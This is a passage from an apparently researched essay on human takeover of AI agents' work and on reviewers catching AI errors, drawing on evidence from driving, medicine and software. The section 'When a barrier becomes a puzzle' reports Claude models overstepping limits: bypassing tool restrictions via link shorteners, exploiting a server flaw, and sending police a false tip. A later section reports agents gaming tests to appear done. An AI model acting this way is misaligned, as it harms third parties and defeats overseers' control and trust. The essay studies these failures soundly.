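None of this shows how often the agent should have handed work back but didn't. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and Claude itself categorized the reasons for stopping. To measure missed handbacks, researchers would have to examine sessions in which the agent carried on and judge whether it should have stopped. Experiments that deliberately remove details come closer to measuring this, and commercial coding tools in those experiments seldom asked about them.

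### When a barrier becomes a puzzle

Agents sometimes carry on after a clear signal to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

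A confidence threshold wouldn't necessarily prevent this behaviour. An agent can be almost certain, correctly, that a workaround will succeed and still not have permission to use it. It therefore needs a rule for what it may do as well as an estimate of how likely it is to fail.

Rules can have gaps too. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. When it came to a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the police a made-up tip about seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident,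 so nobody could have taken over in time.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is cruder than teaching a model when to stop, but it works even when the model fails to recognise a problem. The published cases are failures, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction. Claude does sometimes stop, since 12% of Claude Code's pauses were requests for missing credentials or access.

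A less drastic option is to require approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Stopping for each one would interrupt about one action in 125. These actions are hard to identify, because a web form that sends a false murder tip looks much like one that searches a catalogue.

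### How quickly can a driver take over?

The most careful measurements of people's readiness to take over come from studies of automated cars. A *conditionally automated* car drives itself in suitable conditions while the driver reads or writes emails. If the car meets something it can't handle, such as roadworks or a failed sensor, it sounds an alert and the driver has to take over.

In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), 30 people took over control of a car in a driving simulator. They took 3.12 seconds to react on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. Visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration didn't significantly affect how fast people reacted, but the gap and the acceleration did affect how long they then took to get the car under control.

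A safe system has to allow for slow drivers, so the spread of reaction times matters as much as the average. If reaction times followed a bell curve, about 95% would fall between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds, and one in 1,000 would exceed 5 seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 91 metres in the average time and 146 metres in 5 seconds. Very slow reactions are probably more common among real drivers than a bell curve predicts, and people in a simulator know that an alert is likely, so they may react faster than they would on the road.

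Average takeover times are also hard to compare between experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a systematic review, describes substantial variation between drivers and cites an earlier analysis in which people generally took longer when they had more time. A slow takeover may therefore mean the driver looked around before acting, which is often good.

The best length of warning depends on what the designer wants to improve. In research cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study found that they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. To give even 16 seconds' warning at 65 mph, a car must detect the problem about 465 metres ahead. It can do so for a motorway exit or planned roadworks, but often not for a crash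 that has just happened, like the one that led to Waymo's second freeway incident in November.

### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the Uber crash in Tempe shows how a late handback can leave a person no chance to respond. Uber's test car detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road at night 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It never correctly predicted her path.

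The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation usually worked. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

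The driver was supposed to watch the road throughout, not wait for an alert. But Uber still chose a threshold when it set the one-second pause, accepting later interventions to get fewer needless ones. A warning at first detection would have left the average driver in the simulator experiment about 2.5 seconds to act after reacting. But drivers would soon have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded at every object the car couldn't classify.

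### Making the work able to wait

When nobody takes over in time, the outcome depends on whether the machine can stop safely. A car can pull onto the hard shoulder if there is one, but stopping in a live lane creates a new danger. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all, so its pilots have to be ready to take over every time.

A truck with nobody aboard must bring itself to a safe stop, because no one can take the wheel within three seconds. Once it has stopped, remote staff have minutes to work out what went wrong. This makes the human part of the handback much easier, but only because the truck must handle the most dangerous few seconds alone.

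Office work offers more freedom. An agent can edit a copy of a database, save its progress before each risky step and leave anything irreversible until last. If it stops, the person can take as long as they need to continue the work. They still have to catch up on what happened, which gets harder as agents work for longer. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

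### Do experienced people lose the skill?

Even someone with plenty of time may no longer be good at the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was used, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

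The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the doctors did without AI in roughly the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

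With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was better than their results without it over the same period, but no better than their results before the clinics had AI. If a trial had compared only days with AI and days without it, the whole difference would have looked like a gain from the software, even though some of it may have come from doctors getting worse on the days without AI.

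Another possible explanation for the fall is that doctors were busier and looked less carefully. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

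The clinics with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

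A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
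|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up AI, but the work discussed here is handed back to people who still use AI regularly, so the Polish study is more relevant.

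A third study also looked at examinations without AI at a clinic that still used it, and found no decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about that study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the software.

The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor doctors' skills, but it is too uncertain to establish that AI erodes them. In all three studies, the doctors still guided the instrument and inspected the bowel themselves. Someone who gives AI the whole middle of a job gets much less practice, so their risk of losing skills may be higher than in these studies.

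### What do people learn when AI does the work?

Experienced doctors already had the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn a new skill when AI helps them. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. None of the programmers had used Trio, the library the tasks required, which is for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

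The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the problem wasn't limited to beginners.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

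| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
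| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who had AI write everything came closest to giving it the middle of the job. They finished only 2.5 minutes faster than those who asked it about concepts, and they scored far lower. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

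The quiz came right after the tasks, and Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, notes that quiz scores may not predict long-term skill. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because working out what to ask a chatbot at least makes them think about the problem.

### Can people practise separately?

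People who never do the routine work still have to learn to judge it. Supporters of dividing work this way can reply that separate training would teach them, much as airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. A simulator can also present rare failures that someone might not meet in years of ordinary work.

Practice need not use up all the time that AI saves. Suppose doing a job by hand takes five times as long as reviewing the AI's version. If people did one job in 10 themselves and reviewed the rest, the average human time per job would be 1.4 times that of a review, still 72% less than doing everything by hand. But a manager under pressure can cut the extra time immediately, while the loss of skill may take years to show.

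Exercises are also better at teaching general skills than local knowledge. A trainee could learn to debug Python from made-up problems, but wouldn't learn why a company's billing code has an odd exception for one customer. People tend to pick up this local knowledge while working on the real system, and they need it to write a good specification and to take over a half-finished job.

AI can help with the teaching. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond them. Developers also described learning new skills with AI. These are self-reports, however, and Choudhuri warns that AI can provide skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people's judgment has to keep up.

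An employer can't tell from finished work whether someone who used AI has gained the skill to do it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output when only one has gained the skill. Yao's data fit the idea that supervised contests without AI select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice.

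Organisations could borrow that approach by occasionally stopping an agent partway through a real but harmless job and asking someone to finish it without AI. An unannounced drill would show whether the person can still do the work and how long they take to understand where it stands. It wouldn't test whether the agent would have stopped by itself, so the organisation would also have to plant problems that the agent should hand back and count how many it does.

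## Does the person at the end catch the errors?

When an agent finishes a job without handing anything back, the reviewer is the last person who can find its mistakes. Reviewers can miss mistakes because they have too much to read, because faulty work looks right, or because they have come to trust the agent after a run of good results. Software teams have the best records of how much reviewers have to read, and medical studies come closest to measuring what reviewers miss.

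### Too much to read

A maintainer has to approve each pull request, or proposed code change. Pull requests used to take a person some time to write, which limited how many arrived. Agents have removed much of that limit. GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Some projects now turn some pull requests away. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes those from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.

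The largest study of what happens inside companies is a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises it. Chen and Stratton followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare firms that had just started using coding agents with firms that hadn't.

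| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time spent in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Reviewers at these firms seem to have responded by reading more carefully. The firms also put an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. If the figures for pull requests and bug reports are both per developer, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter.

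Woodruff, a software developer, argued that most teams facing large amounts of AI code would approve it without really looking. He withdrew the claim days later, after reading the paper, but still has two reservations. The data came from firms that pay for engineering analytics, which may be more disciplined than most. The paper also has no data on outages, which a count of bug reports can miss.

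A study of a single company is less reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before, a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment, and automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did.

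The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the share that needed fixes after merging. But if the number of changes doubles and the same share goes wrong, the company has twice as many bad changes to deal with.

Reviewers may have commented less in the study by He and colleagues than in the other study because the company had made merged pull requests its measure of success, and a reviewer who asks for changes holds that number down. This is a guess, since He and colleagues had no similar company without a target to compare it with.

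Firms that sell tools to developers report bigger changes. Faros AI found that the median time in review was 441.5% longer in the periods when its customers used AI most than when they used it least. It also reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review. If that figure is a count, and the total number of merged pull requests grew by more than 31.3%, the share merged without review fell. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes Faros AI's 2025 data, in which teams that used AI heavily had 9% more bugs but merged 98% more pull requests, so bugs grew more slowly than merged pull requests.

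### Does more code mean more failed releases?

Mert Demirer, who co-wrote the model of AI chains, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI tools, excluding agents that work unattended, raised coding activity by 140% but releases by only 30%. With those agents included, coding activity rose by up to 180%. The researchers attribute the gap between coding and releases to steps that people still do, such as review.

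DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals, has looked at whether releases fail more often when teams use AI. *DORA 2025* found that AI speeds up delivery "but often at the cost of stability" if a team's foundations are weak, in the words of the programme's leader, Harvey (2025). Instability here means that releases often fail or need urgent repair. Harvey told TechTarget that DORA measured the effects in standard deviations, so they don't show how many more releases failed. The effects are also associations from a survey, and teams that were already in trouble may have turned to AI for help.

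More recent data points to some recovery. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from Confident Commit, a newsletter by the testing company CircleCI, covers 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. The success rate on teams' main code had risen from a five-year low. But unfinished work was increasing, with 40% more side branches active on a typical day than at the start of the year.

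There is little public evidence of outages caused by AI-written changes that a person had approved. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer mentioned outages at their company caused by AI-generated code. The company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code, but the account doesn't show who had checked the changes that failed.

So far, most of the extra reading has shown up as delay, which firms have a strong reason to cut. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will speed up review by loosening the rules for approval. Approval times alone would not show whether review got faster because of better tools or less careful reading.

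It's also hard to add reviewers quickly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the Harvard data, and new employees need time to learn it.

### Work that looks right

A reviewer with plenty of time can still accept a faulty result if nothing about it looks wrong. In software, passing tests is the most common sign that a change is sound. METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, compared test results with the judgment of the people who maintain the code.

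METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

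The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how inconsistent such decisions are. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that had already been merged. This may be partly because they were reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks. But the low rate also suggests that whether a sound change is accepted depends a good deal on who reviews it and when.

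METR's result is encouraging in that the maintainers found serious faults in some of the changes even though they knew the changes had passed the tests. We don't know what share of the faults they missed, because nobody had a complete list. The agents had only one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

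To measure a miss rate, researchers have to know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 by planting them. In their simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained a significant error:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
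- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors. With a 65% miss rate, about two-thirds of the accepted work from the three-step AI chain described earlier would be faulty, compared with 22% at the 10% miss rate assumed there.

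Those percentages also show that doctors can edit a draft without catching its error. For each faulty draft, at least four of the 20 doctors edited the message, perhaps to improve the tone or add a detail, but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about those doctors.

The doctors didn't notice how poorly they were doing. Fifteen of the 20 believed the drafts were safe to use, and at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply containing an error.

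The drafts on ketoacidosis and the blood clot were dangerous because of what they left out. A doctor who reads only the reply sees sensible advice about a stomach bug. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to reread the patient's message and consider what else could be wrong, which the AI was supposed to do. Sarah Preum, who co-led a study of more than 146,000 patient conversations, says that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Her team found that drafts could add to clinicians' editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

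### What doctors do with drafts in real clinics

Doctors in real clinics seem much less willing to send what AI writes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of which followed clinicians who had drafts in their normal inbox. In three of these pilots, clinicians initially used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of the three they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians in pilots almost always had to edit a draft before sending it.

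The two kinds of study are compatible. In the simulation, the doctors' task was to review each draft, whereas clinicians in the pilots could ignore it and write their own reply. They may have thrown out most of the bad drafts, but we don't know how many faulty ones they sent, because nobody planted errors or independently checked every reply they sent.

The pilots do show that careful handling takes time. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. The drafts saved no time, though the extra time may be worthwhile if the replies are better.

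Biro's simulation involved only 20 doctors and made-up patients, and doctors also make mistakes in messages they write themselves. More than one in five drafts were faulty, probably a higher proportion than in a real inbox. But the result may not be too pessimistic, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suspect that doctors' attention had already begun to slip in the simulation because most of the drafts were fine.

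### Trust that grows with experience

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how reviewers change over the years, which a single session can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 117,063 chest scans that 389 radiologists read in one hospital system. Doctors had ordered the scans to check for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. Between 2019 and 2022, eight sites introduced software that flags possible clots with an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area.

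In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall could mean that the radiologists learned. They may have seen what happened to patients whose flags they had dismissed and realised that the software was usually right. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier gave AI too little weight, so a high rejection rate at the start could have been a mistake that experience corrected. The fall could also mean that these radiologists became complacent and stopped checking.

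The rejection rate alone can't tell us which. Suppose that of every 100 flags, 88 are real clots and 12 are false alarms.

| | Flags rejected | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second year, if they became complacent | 12 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

With these invented figures, the complacent radiologists make as many mistakes as before. They miss fewer clots but accept nine false alarms, which could lead to patients getting blood thinners they don't need.

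To find out what happened, researchers would need the right answer for a random sample of flagged scans from each year. A panel of specialists could read those scans without seeing the software's finding or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would still be rejecting most of the false alarms in the second year. A hospital could also hide the alert on some scans until the radiologist had written down an answer, to see whether the radiologist still judged scans well without it.

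The existing data provides only weak evidence. Death rates after the scans stayed roughly the same, but they would have barely changed even if the newly accepted flags were all correct. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so an 18-point fall in rejections affects about 2% of all scans. Treating a clot cuts the risk of death from over 30% to under 10%. Even if every newly accepted flag was a real clot that would otherwise have gone untreated, mortality would have fallen by only about 0.4 percentage points from a base of 5%. Other changes, such as the rise in emergency patients from 56% to 75% of scans, could easily have hidden a fall that small.

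Five years after the software arrived, the typical radiologist rejected none of its positive findings. This could reflect small numbers rather than complacency, because many radiologists in the study read few of these scans. Someone who reads five or six a month would see about seven positive findings a year, and one who rejects 12% of them on average would reject none in about 41% of years. The most sceptical radiologists became more sceptical again after the second year, and by the fifth they were rejecting about half.

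Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the software didn't flag, neither a radiologist nor the software found a clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared the clot, and only 3.8% of patients came back for another scan. Patients reach radiologists more or less by chance, and the researchers plan to use this to estimate how AI affects diagnostic skill.

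Software studies disagree about trust too. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their GitHub sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if projects now require someone to look at each change but reviewers are growing less careful.

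Even a reviewed change may not have had an independent check. In the same GitHub data, 40.1% of agent pull requests had no reviewer besides the developer who gave the agent the task, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests that had no reviewer besides their author. Someone who left a requirement out of the specification is likely to forget it again in the review.

### When faults are made to pass

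Nobody designs planted errors or honest slips to get past the particular reviewer. But AI agents sometimes cheat by getting a task marked as done without doing it as intended. How often they cheat may depend on the model. For example, one model might cheat in one run in 125 and a cheaper one in half of its runs.

A reviewer who has spent months learning what the first model's mistakes look like could be badly unprepared if the company switches to the cheaper one. Similarly, a hospital has to check its threshold again after it updates its screening software.

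Cheating also undermines shortcuts that work for honest mistakes. Reviewers often check first whether the tests pass and whether the summary makes sense, and an agent that has altered a test to suit its code will do well on both. The model that rarely cheats poses a different problem, since a reviewer who sees one case in 125 will seldom expect it.

### Smaller batches and planted errors

Teams can give reviewers less to take in at once. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes how days of work with AI on a new feature produced an enormous pull request, which showed her team that reviewing had become its bottleneck. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a reader's summary of DORA's 2025 report, Sev (2026) writes that working in small batches and being able to undo changes easily protect teams against instability.

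This is sensible advice, but it won't help much if an agent sends ten small changes instead of one large one. The reviewer then has the same amount to read, and may miss a fault that appears only when the changes work together. Limiting how much work can wait for review at once would address the workload more directly, but it would leave some of the agent's capacity unused, which managers may find hard to accept.

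Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A software team could slip known faults into some pull requests and remove them before release. Reviewers might also look harder if they knew a fault could be there.

A team would need to plant quite a few errors to learn much. If a reviewer catches all of 20, we can be 95% confident only that the miss rate for such errors is below about 14%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch around 60 without a miss. The test also covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so a reviewer who catches every wrong variable might still overlook a missing requirement.

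### Can AI check AI?

In the Harvard data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) found 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In about 45,000 of them, one identifiable product had reviewed another's work.

That is only about 18%, which matters because a second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a person and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of faults, only 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30% do when they miss exactly the same faults. The economist Christian Catalini makes this point about AI checking AI in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, warning of a false sense of confidence if both systems share the same assumptions. Using a different company's model should help, but models trained on similar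 material may still miss similar faults.

An AI reviewer can also make the person less careful if they see its approval and assume the work is done. The German breast-screening study suggests a better order. When the software rated a scan as suspicious, it alerted the radiologist only after they had judged the scan normal. A coding tool could likewise hold its comments until the human reviewer had finished. The review would take somewhat longer, since the AI would no longer catch simple mistakes first.

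### Proofs and what they leave to people

For some software, a computer can check a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property. Once the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read the code to know that the property holds. Such proofs have usually taken a huge amount of work. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took 20 person-years.

AI could save people much of the work of verifying software by writing the proofs. For example, an AI model might prove that test programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and the input stays within a set size.

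A person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is enough. The statement doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The reviewer now checks the specification instead of the code. The specification is usually much shorter but can be harder to judge.

The two .NET changes described at the start show how far this could help. To prove that the Base64 decoder never wrongly reports a lack of space, the agent would have had to fix the related faults as well as the reported one. But a proof that the regular expression parser now rejected the odd syntax would not have made that change correct, because the parser was supposed to accept it.

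Most of the work discussed in this section has no such specification. Nobody can define in formal logic what makes a reply to a worried parent correct, so people will still have to read doctors' messages to check them.

### What the law assumes about reviewers

US law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration advises developers to explain the software's logic and supporting data in plain language. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

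The condition is about whether a clinician could check a recommendation. The doctors in Biro's study could have checked the drafts against the patients' messages, but most of them still missed the errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more realistic about this. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding them and stopping them. It also names automation bias and calls for overseers to remain aware of it. But knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the article sets no maximum miss rate. An employer could train a reviewer, give them the power to reject anything and then send them more work than they can read. If something went wrong, the reviewer would be in the moral crumple zone.

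The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately.
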